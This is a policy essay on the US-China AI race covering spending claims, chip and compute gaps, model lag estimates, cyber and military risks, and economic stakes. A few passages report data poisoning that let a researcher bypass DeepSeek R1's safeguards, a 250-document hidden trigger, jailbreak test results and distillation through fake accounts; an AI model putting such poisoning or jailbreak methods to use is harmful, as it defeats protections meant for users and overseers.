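The only source Alexandr Wang cites for the two figures is a budget summary by the law firm Pillsbury. It gives no total, but the requests it lists for individual agencies add up to about $5.3 billion, and several are minimums, so his US figure of $5.5 billion is plausible. The summary contains nothing about China. His Chinese figure is identical to a forecast by the market research company International Data Corporation (IDC), which appeared in CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023). The forecast covered all spending in China's AI market, including by banks, shops and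 factories. Wang apparently mistook the whole country's spending for its government's and compared it with the budget requests of American federal agencies.

IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) allows a proper comparison. It put the American share at more than half of the world total, or over $77 billion. American buyers were therefore spending more than five times as much as Chinese buyers, and the version in TIME had the comparison backwards.

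His original sentence, about governments, may have been roughly right by accident. Recorded Future's figure of $16 billion a year for guidance funds is 2.7 times the $5.9 billion that Stanford HAI found in federal AI grants and contracts for 2024, which is the same ratio from entirely different numbers. The government comparison is a fair point about how the two states behave, but it has little bearing on which country is investing more in AI.

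Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also said at the hearing that China was spending almost ten times as much on AI as the United States "as a percent of their military budget". China's official military budget is less than half of America's, so even if the claim is right, the ratio in dollars would be much lower.

In April 2025, Alexandr Wang (2025) told another House committee that the two countries were in "a neck-and-neck race", with China ahead on data, America ahead on compute and the two level on algorithms. He no longer led with the three-to-one ratio, but he said China would spend at least $110 billion on chip manufacturing that year. In a footnote, he cited a news report on a forecast by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association. SEMI's $110 billion was for chipmaking equipment worldwide, of which China's share was about $38 billion.

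Neither error shows that the underlying worry is wrong. But Scale AI stood to gain from the alarm, since the December statement asked Congress for $500 million to prepare government data for AI, which is Scale's business. Members of Congress heard the ratio without its sources and could not easily check it.

### From money to chips, models and users

AI spending can take from a few months to more than a decade to show results, depending on what the money buys.

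New chip industries take the longest to build. Beijing set up its Big Fund for semiconductors in 2014. Chan reports that Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of China's market for AI chips in 2025, up from 10 percent at most before 2023, and some of that gain came from American rules that kept Nvidia's best products out. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but commercial use is probably still years away. Expanding existing plants is quicker. SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, using older machines that waste more of each silicon wafer.

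Data centres take a year or more to build. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract for computing capacity from the software company Oracle that begins only in 2027. Training a model on the finished machines then takes months. High-Flyer went through both stages. It had its 10,000 chips by mid-2022 at the latest, and R1 came out at least two and a half years later.

Use can spread very fast after that. At the beginning of 2024, Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. By March 2026 the figure was about 140 trillion, according to the head of China's National Data Administration, whom BOFIT cites. Tokens measure activity, though, and a company can use many of them without becoming more productive. Any effect on national productivity would come later still.

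The most useful measures for early warning are therefore near the start of this sequence: advanced chip output, chipmaking equipment, power supply and data centres under construction. Installed compute comes next and gives perhaps a year's notice of better models. Benchmark scores measure what models can do now, but they trail the investment that made those models possible. Revenue and productivity trail further behind. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that changes in China's power grid or in American building permits will affect the race years before they affect benchmark scores.

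Spending totals are hard to place in this order because they mix different kinds of money. Money for a chip plant is a very early signal, money for finished chips is a fairly early one, and money that a local fund has promised to a start-up may never produce anything.

The United States is ahead on most of the early measures. Chhabra, the Anthropic witness, told the Senate that the contest for the best models depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". JPMorganChase also calls hardware America's clearest advantage, and sees China's lead in energy widening.

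The compute gap is easiest to see in individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but it is limited by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing for the same amount of power.

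The seven percent figure compares two buildings and shouldn't be read as a national ratio, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites and Chinese companies also use computers abroad. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that China also trails nationally, with American chip restrictions holding its total data-centre computing power substantially below America's.

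The gap between individual chips may also grow. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, told a House committee in January that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, quoting Chris McGuire, a former official. McGuire used Huawei's published plans to predict a ratio of 17 to 1 by 2027. Huawei compensates by wiring hundreds of weaker chips into one system. This works but uses more electricity, which China has in abundance. It also takes a lot of chips, so the planned fivefold rise in Chinese chip output deserves more attention in Washington than another guidance fund.

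### How far behind are China's models?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models use several methods, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

| Estimate | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | May 2025 | Public ratings from users' votes, other benchmarks and expert opinion (Recorded Future) |
| "Several months or more" | April 2026 | Judgement from a range of industry benchmarks (Chan) |
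| 2.7 percent | April 2026 | Ratings of each country's top model (Stanford HAI) |
| About 7 months | August 2026 | Performance on a combined index of many benchmarks (Epoch AI, in BOFIT) |

Epoch AI measures the gap in months as the time between an American model first reaching a given score on its index and a Chinese model matching it. This measure is easy to interpret, but it compares a Chinese model with an older American one, so it doesn't measure how much the newest American model can do that no Chinese model can.

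Stanford's 2.7 percent is harder to interpret. It comes from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The percentage itself means little because the Elo scale has no natural zero, but the best models score around 1,500, so it corresponds to a lead of about 40 points. Under the Elo formula, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That is a small advantage on everyday questions. The advantage might be much larger on long programming jobs or hard scientific problems, which few visitors to the site will try.

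The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between US and Chinese models "collapsed" to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in scores on tests marked out of 100, while the 2.7 percent is a percentage of an Elo rating. China has clearly caught up a good deal since 2023, but subtracting these figures doesn't show by how much.

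For the same reason, estimates of three to six months in 2025 and seven months in 2026 don't prove that the gap has grown. FDD quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, as saying that "the gap may not be narrowing" and could even be widening. JPMorganChase disagrees and thinks benchmarks exaggerate the American lead. None of the estimates fully accounts for models that laboratories hold back. Anthropic, for instance, released its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, to the public only in a heavily restricted version. Rhodium Group's analysts expected China to have something comparable within months.

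### Why a tenth of the spending buys a near match

Part of the explanation is that each further improvement in a model takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a large ratio in compute becomes a fairly short delay. If the leading laboratories quadruple their compute each year and a rival always has a tenth of what they have, the rival would reach the leaders' present level in about 20 months. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, the delay falls to about 11 months. These growth rates are only illustrative, and a tenth of the data-centre spending isn't the same as a tenth of the compute for one model. But the calculation helps explain how a gap of seven months can exist alongside a spending ratio of ten to one.

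Much American spending also goes to purposes other than building better models. A data centre that runs models for customers costs as much as one that trains them. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's 2025 compute bill at $16.3 billion, only about half of it for research.

Chinese developers have worked hard to do more with fewer chips. Chan describes three of their methods:

- **Mixture of experts.** The developer divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can then store a great deal of knowledge while doing far less calculation per answer.
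- **Sparse attention.** A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, which becomes very expensive in long documents. DeepSeek's version picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter.
- **Quantisation.** The developer stores the model's numbers with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and runs faster, though Chan notes that very low precision can make its answers worse.

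American laboratories also use such techniques, but Chinese companies depend on them more because they have less compute. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

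Many Chinese laboratories release their models' parameters and detailed technical reports, so good ideas, and the savings they bring, soon spread to other companies. For example, Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Chinese researchers can also read American papers, and once a competitor has shown that a method works, they don't have to pay for all the failed experiments that came before it.

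Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is another shortcut. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large Chinese campaigns to collect answers from their models. Chan considers these campaigns serious but says they can't fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese labs have published innovations of their own.

Chinese developers also have more compute than their domestic spending suggests. Some use smuggled chips, and others rent computers from foreign cloud companies. Rented computers count as the cloud companies' capital expenditure, and smuggled chips may not appear in any statistics. Rhodium Group calls smuggling, renting and distillation partial solutions that new American rules could close off. If that happened, the gap between Chinese and American models might come to resemble the gap in spending.

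### What totals can't settle

The United States outspends China on AI in every category except direct state investment, so officials who warn that China is outspending America are mostly wrong. Some hawks now acknowledge this. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China is an adversary that wants to overtake the United States by 2030, but also that it resorts to theft because it is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. On this view, low Chinese spending is not reassuring, because the shortage of money is part of what makes China dangerous.

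People who think the danger is exaggerated can't rely on spending totals either. If the United States has 23 times as much private investment as China but leads by seven months, it could keep a large spending advantage and still lose the lead after a bad year or a good idea from a Chinese developer.

The trailing-indicator argument can also work in America's favour. The models compared in 2026 ran largely on compute ordered a year or more earlier, when the private investment ratio was closer to 12 to 1 than to 23 to 1. Much of American companies' current spending won't affect their models until 2027 or later. If compute matters as much as most laboratories believe, today's small gap between American and Chinese models doesn't yet reflect that spending and should grow. If it doesn't grow, that will be good evidence that extra spending no longer buys much of a lead.

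Some people in China worry that their own country is falling behind. A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global contrasts an American boom, in which AI investment made up almost half of economic growth in the first quarter, with China's "sputtering" investment. It warns of permanent technological obsolescence if the slump lasts. Since China has no comparable stock market boom to finance data centres, the commentary calls for the state and its banks to pay for them and accepts that some of the money will be wasted. American spending is thus already being used to argue for more Chinese state investment, which would in turn give American officials new figures to cite.

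The ratio may not last. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, points out that American investment depends on private investors and on chip companies that finance their own customers. Nvidia, for example, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in rent and power costs for an OpenAI data centre that will use its chips. If demand falls short, losses could spread quickly from one company to the next, and investors could insist on sudden cuts. Chinese state funds and banks can keep funding weak projects for longer. Cytera doesn't think an American crash would put China in the lead, because China would still lack the best chips. But a crash would give Chinese companies time to keep building and learning while their competitors paused.

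## What would a Chinese lead in AI cost American security?

A Chinese lead in AI would probably harm American security first through hacking, because a government can use a new model almost at once, while defenders need months to repair the flaws it finds. Most other military uses depend on equipment, training and organisation, which change slowly, so a lead of a few months would matter much less there. The big exception would be a lead that keeps growing because AI does much of the research for the next generation of AI. That idea was speculative for years, but some evidence for it appeared in November 2026.

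Several of the people who make the security case have an interest in it. Feith (2026), a former State Department and National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked a Senate committee for tighter export controls. Mahmood's employer, the America First Policy Institute, promotes President Trump's AI agenda. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls for action against the Chinese laboratories that compete with the company. But Anthropic has also given up some sales for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based.

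### Weapons, spying and hacking

Feith argues that AI has made "personalized warfare" possible. On the first night of the 12-day war in 2025, Israel struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders, and Feith says no country could have targeted so many individuals before. He also cites Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked strategic aircraft with drones launched from deep inside Russia. He argues that countries that master this kind of war will hold enormous advantages.

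Neither Israel nor Ukraine leads in frontier models, so both operations, though new and impressive, are poor evidence that a country must lead in AI to fight this way. Mahmood told Congress that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons using Chinese AI technology, so those forces already face some of the danger without a Chinese lead.

With a better model, China could also get more out of stolen data. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists past Chinese hacks, including the theft of US government personnel records and of Equifax's data on about half of all Americans. Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team studying AI and cybersecurity, adds that some people now keep complete records of their conversations for AI systems to use. These records often contain things they would otherwise tell only a therapist or a spouse. No spy agency has the staff to read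 all of this, but a model could search it for officials with debts or secrets. China could also run a better model on files it stole years ago, so a lead in AI might soon benefit its intelligence agencies.

The argument that a Chinese lead would harm American security is stronger for hacking, because there is a working example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to a preview of Mythos, its model that can hack by itself. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

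This assumes that the laboratory would have handed it over. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees some truth in that assumption, because Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply in his newsletter ChinAI, he cites a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover and whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports.

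Being first to find software flaws matters because repairs are slow. Lohn explains that writing a patch is often easier than installing it. Some systems can't easily be restarted, and a bad patch can crash the computers it is meant to protect, so organisations delay. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch, work out which flaw it fixes and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. If American companies have the best AI model, they can at least warn one another before the flaws become public, whereas if China had it, American defenders might learn of a flaw only after an attack.

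Even so, Lohn describes the overall danger as "more hypothetical than realized" and thinks it isn't yet clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The best-known Chinese attack of this kind combined about twenty AI models, each with its own job, with ordinary hacking tools. America's lead in AI didn't stop this attack, which the attacker ran on models from Anthropic, an American company.

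A Chinese lead could also benefit criminals and terrorists. Chinese laboratories often release their models as open-weight, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Dangerous new abilities now tend to appear first in American models that their developers control, which gives defenders some months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. That warning time could disappear if the leading model were open-weight. A leading Chinese model might not be, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

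### What a seven-month lag means

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. How much a seven-month gap matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving.

To measure progress in AI, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

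At one doubling every 3.6 months, a seven-month lead is about 1.94 doublings, so the leader's models handle tasks about 3.8 times (2^1.94) as long as the follower's. When the leader's models can handle 27-hour tasks, the follower's can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

The result depends heavily on how far Chinese models lag. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they may end up as much as nine months behind. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

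| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Smallest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | Average gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 9 months | Possible gap (Ahmed) | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | Low end of Anthropic's goal | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 14 months | Largest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 15 | 1.8 hours |
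| 24 months | High end of Anthropic's goal | about 100 | 16 minutes |

If China were seven months ahead instead, the same sum would leave American models at 7 hours.

The calculation assumes that Chinese models are as far behind on METR's tasks as on Epoch AI's index. It also assumes a steady pace of progress, which is doubtful over long periods. METR put the best model of March 2025 at about an hour, but counting back from 27 hours at that pace gives only about 34 minutes for that date. The last rows of the table therefore exaggerate the gap.

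Measurement error should affect the ratio between the two countries less than it affects either country's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. If both countries' figures are wrong by the same factor, the leader's time horizon might be 12 hours or 62, but the ratio stays at 3.8. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the ratio between 3.4 and 4.5.

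The 3.8 figure does not measure relative military power, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases in task length. Models also do worse on ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI had found.

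A 50% success rate is also much more useful in some kinds of conflict than in others. A hacker can try a hundred times and knows at once when an attempt has worked, but a commander can't use a targeting system that is wrong half the time, and may never find out whether a campaign plan was the best one available. METR also gave models tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a war is surely more like designing those tests than like fixing software.

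### Can an army use a lead of months?

A military that takes ten years to adopt new AI models gains little from a seven-month lead. Anthropic thinks adoption will be far quicker, and that a government could field a new targeting or drone-coordination capability "in weeks, not years". It reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to direct swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Ding thinks this is far off. He has studied more than ten technologies that, like AI, have uses across the economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it mainly affected communication, transport and logistics, which attract less attention than new weapons. He also points out that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is about how quickly the two sides in the Ukraine war develop weapons. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

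However, electricity needed wires, motors and generators, whereas an army can load new software onto drones it already owns. Ding accepts that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. But he points to OpenAI, where three engineers built a product entirely with AI-written code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's code, and they had to reorganise their jobs around the AI. An army would have to make similar adjustments across hundreds of thousands of people.

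Both sides may be right, because a lead in AI could affect hacking sooner than it affects naval or air power. Hackers are few, work on computers and can switch models in an afternoon, while navies and air forces are large and use ships and aircraft that last for decades.

It is also unclear which country would adopt AI faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that even if the two countries' AI were equal, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Chhabra adds that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity over 200 times as large. He told the Senate that America could sprint ahead on models and "still lose the marathon". Ding replies that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China lags significantly in sharing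 technology, facilities and people between industry and the military.

Chhabra's figures support building more ships more strongly than they support concern about AI models. A country with 200 times its opponent's shipbuilding capacity has an advantage in a long war whether its AI is seven months ahead or behind.

The US military also has trouble using its current lead in AI. Mahmood reports that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, named insider threats at AI companies and tampering with models as obstacles to some uses of AI. Mahmood also says that some leading American laboratories no longer sold to the Pentagon as of April 2026, citing a news report about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

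### A lead that keeps growing

All of this assumes that the lead stays about the same size, but the most alarming argument is that it might grow. If AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, which widens its lead. It might eventually have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate the world. Anthropic makes the milder argument that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods, and that this advantage "compounds" as models take over the research.

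In a January 2025 essay, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the 2026 paper forecasts "transformative" AI by 2028. Ding mocks these timetables, saying that people in the field have told him since 2017 that such AI was two years away.

About five months after that reply, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the best evidence so far for the argument. METR's investigators, who had unusual access to the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI systems for research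 than a team of the best human researchers.

The public can't check much of this. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what was removed could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other AI developers, which is at least consistent with its fear of leaks.

A speed-up doesn't automatically produce a runaway lead. Suppose American laboratories are seven months ahead and suddenly double their speed, and Chinese laboratories do the same when their models reach the same level seven months later. By then the Americans are ahead by 14 months of progress at the old pace, but the gap stops growing. China still reaches each point seven months late, so the American lead is more valuable than before but not permanent.

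Suppose the Chinese laboratories never speed up, perhaps because they don't have enough chips to run many AI researchers. The gap then grows by a month every month, and after a year it equals 19 months of progress at the old pace. So a lead keeps growing only if something, most likely a shortage of compute, stops the follower from speeding up too.

China has less computing power than America, which makes a runaway Chinese lead less likely than a runaway American one. Mahmood fears that China might pool its chips and researchers under state control, but he also cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own only a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. If a Chinese laboratory reached the critical point first, American companies would have plenty of chips with which to follow. A runaway Chinese lead would become more likely if China caught up in chips.

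The leader would also have to turn its better AI into power over a country with nuclear weapons. Mahmood cites a Georgetown study which found that the Chinese military wants AI that can "detect U.S. naval assets on and under the sea". Submarines can deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them all, so a reliable way to find them would be a much more serious threat than a better chatbot. Developing one would also take sensors, ships and years of testing, and the other side would notice some of that.

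The trailing-indicator concern is strongest here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one can still argue from public models alone that progress hasn't sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. That view becomes untenable once one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. If a Chinese laboratory were speeding up in the same way and kept its best models private, benchmark scores would show the acceleration late.

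### How a lead leaks

A lead in AI lasts only as long as the leader can keep others from copying its methods. Distillation is the cheapest way to copy them, and Mahmood reports that Chinese laboratories now use large numbers of fake accounts to do it. DeepSeek probably began with a few accounts and a few thousand samples. In February 2026 Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. OpenAI found that those copying its models had also started using them to filter training data and replace human reviewers.

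Mahmood thinks distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. This argument isn't very convincing, because the gap has varied between four and 14 months, and a rival with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute would also trail by a roughly constant time. He concedes that it is hard to say how much distillation has sped up Chinese AI.

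Stealing the model itself would be more serious. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, fit in a file, and a thief with enough chips could run an exact copy the same day. Anthropic's security chief has said he spends almost half his working time protecting model weights. Mahmood repeats insiders' claim that foreign governments regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but names no confirmed case.

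Confirmed theft has involved know-how. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer (not to be confused with Jeffrey Ding), of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including details of how it runs its AI data centres.

Measures against spying can also damage a lead. Mahmood notes that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. Lohn wants the United States to admit more foreign researchers and make them feel welcome, since their arrival also deprives other countries of talent. If many Chinese researchers left because their employers distrusted them, American laboratories might lose more than they would through spying.

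A rival can also sabotage AI models it can't steal. In 2025 a lone Western researcher planted text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek trained R1 on the text, and the researcher could then bypass the model's safeguards at will. In a separate experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to put a hidden trigger into models of up to 13 billion parameters. Mahmood asks what Chinese intelligence, with far more money and with people on the inside, could do to American models. Lohn believes Chinese officials have the same worry about American models and block them partly for that reason.

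Leaks make an American lead less secure, but they also make a Chinese lead less threatening. American laboratories read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, and American intelligence agencies would presumably try to learn the details of a Chinese breakthrough. Distillation can also bring a laboratory close to the model it copies, but the laboratory needs its own discoveries to get ahead.

### Surveillance and control

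Feith worries more broadly about what kind of state will lead in AI. With voice recordings, biometric scans, location data, purchases and medical records, a government can follow and pressure individuals in ways that 20th-century dictators could not. Anthropic adds that repression has always needed people to carry it out, which has limited how far it could go. AI systems could do much of the work of soldiers and police officers, who cost money and sometimes refuse orders.

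China doesn't need a lead in AI to surveil its own population. Its security agencies built the surveillance system in Xinjiang from facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications, long before today's models existed. Better AI would make such systems cheaper and more thorough, even if it weren't the best in the world.

The more important claim for American security is that China, if it led in AI, would spread these tools and its influence abroad. Anthropic says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent. Chhabra fears a repeat of 5G phone networks, where China used subsidies and coercion to crowd out American and allied suppliers. A foreign government that relies on Chinese AI might also be reluctant to side with Washington in a crisis.

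Ding takes AI surveillance seriously but doubts that it turns countries into dictatorships. Many Americans once believed the internet would make countries democratic, and China, Russia and Iran proved them wrong. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who see the same error in the fear that Chinese infrastructure will spread authoritarian rule. They think governments that buy Chinese systems to repress people mostly wanted to already.

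Price may matter more than quality. Lohn thinks American companies are pursuing the most capable AI at any cost, while Chinese companies are pursuing the largest number of users. A country can win the most users without having the most capable models. Chinese models are free to download, good enough for many purposes, and already ahead of American ones in the open-weight category.

### The entente and the fear of losing

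In October 2024 Amodei turned these arguments into a strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

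Anthropic's 2026 paper applies the idea to China with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't have models as good as the 2028 American ones until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done nothing. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster, its hackers have got further into American infrastructure, and its cheap data centres are winning customers around the world.

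In the second scenario, the gap between American and Chinese models is about the same as it is now. The paper warns in its introduction that China might overtake America, but the China it describes in detail is still slightly behind. Its main concern is a small American lead, and it treats losing a large one as a defeat. Someone who thinks the present balance is tolerable will find the second scenario less frightening than Anthropic intends.

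Chinese leaders who believed the first scenario would expect an adversary to have overwhelming AI within two years, which would give them a reason to act before then. They could launch cyberattacks on American data centres or threaten Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly expected states to sabotage any rival that came close to dominance in AI, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Schmidt and Wang took the race seriously, and both had urged Washington to compete harder with China.

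Anthropic thinks a close race would be more dangerous than a large American lead. It expects such a lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing, including talks on AI safety, which the company supports. It also thinks labs would feel more pressure to skip safety work if a rival were just behind them.

The dangerous period is the one in which the United States is still trying to gain a large lead. Once it has one, deterrence may well work. How dangerous that period is depends partly on what each government believes. If Ding is right that AI changes military power over decades, neither side has any reason to strike early, but either might do so if persuaded that the winner would be settled by 2028. Ding adds that tighter chip controls make cooperation harder, and that this could matter a great deal if the two governments one day want to use the chips to check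 what the other is building.

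## What would a Chinese lead in AI cost the American economy?

If China made the best AI models, American AI companies would lose profits and their shares could fall sharply. Most other American businesses would lose much less, because they could use the Chinese models. The gains from a general-purpose technology go mainly to the firms that use it, regardless of who invented it. The greater economic danger is that Chinese industry might learn to use AI faster than American industry, which could happen even if American labs still made the best models.

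People who expect a heavier cost argue that the best models attract profits and talent. They also expect other countries to build on the leader's chips, models and standards, and fear that a rival would gain leverage over customers who depend on its technology.

### Profits, shares and talent

A laboratory with the best model can charge more for it and spend the money on training the next one. American technology companies have grown rich during the AI boom. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Tesla, the least valuable of the "Magnificent Seven" group of leading American technology companies, was worth $1.46 trillion in January 2026, more than the $1.22 trillion combined value of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi.

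But the best Chinese models were only months behind at the time, so model quality can't explain most of that difference. CSIS points to America's deep capital markets and to Chinese subsidies, which draw so many competitors into an industry that few of them earn much. Nvidia, worth about $4.5 trillion on the same figures, grew rich by selling chips to AI labs. A Chinese lead in models might therefore bring Chinese developers less profit than Americans expect.

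The boom also supports the wider American economy, though by less than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 it was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The build-out had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was about 0.6 percent, or roughly $200 billion a year.

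*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an older, more alarming figure from Furman, who calculated that the American economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without spending on data centres and information technology. CSIS repeats the figure as a sign of how much the country has staked on AI. However, Furman simply left that spending out of the total. The 2026 estimate is the better guide to what the country would lose, because it also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates caused by the boom, which hold back other investment, such as housing.

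A Chinese lead wouldn't eliminate the whole $200 billion, because American companies would still need data centres to run models, including Chinese ones. Share prices are more exposed, as Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek released R1 showed. If both the building boom and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the Federal Reserve's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would be painful but well short of a recession. The real damage might be greater, because the model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses, as Furman acknowledges in *What If?*.

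The cost of losing talent is harder to estimate. America has drawn many of its best AI researchers from China, and some of them might stay home if the leading laboratories were in Beijing or Hangzhou. But a country also needs many more ordinary engineers who can adapt AI for use in a warehouse or a hospital, and they don't all move to wherever the best model is.

### The American stack

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, described the AI race as one to get most of the world using the American "stack", meaning American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said in an interview that Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* summarises. He suggested measuring this share by counting the tokens that each country's technology processes, though nobody can easily do that for Chinese systems.

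The argument depends on switching technologies being difficult. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rework it to run on Huawei's, and a company that has built its products around one country's models has to test everything again if it switches to another country's. So a country whose technology is adopted early can expect to sell upgrades for years.

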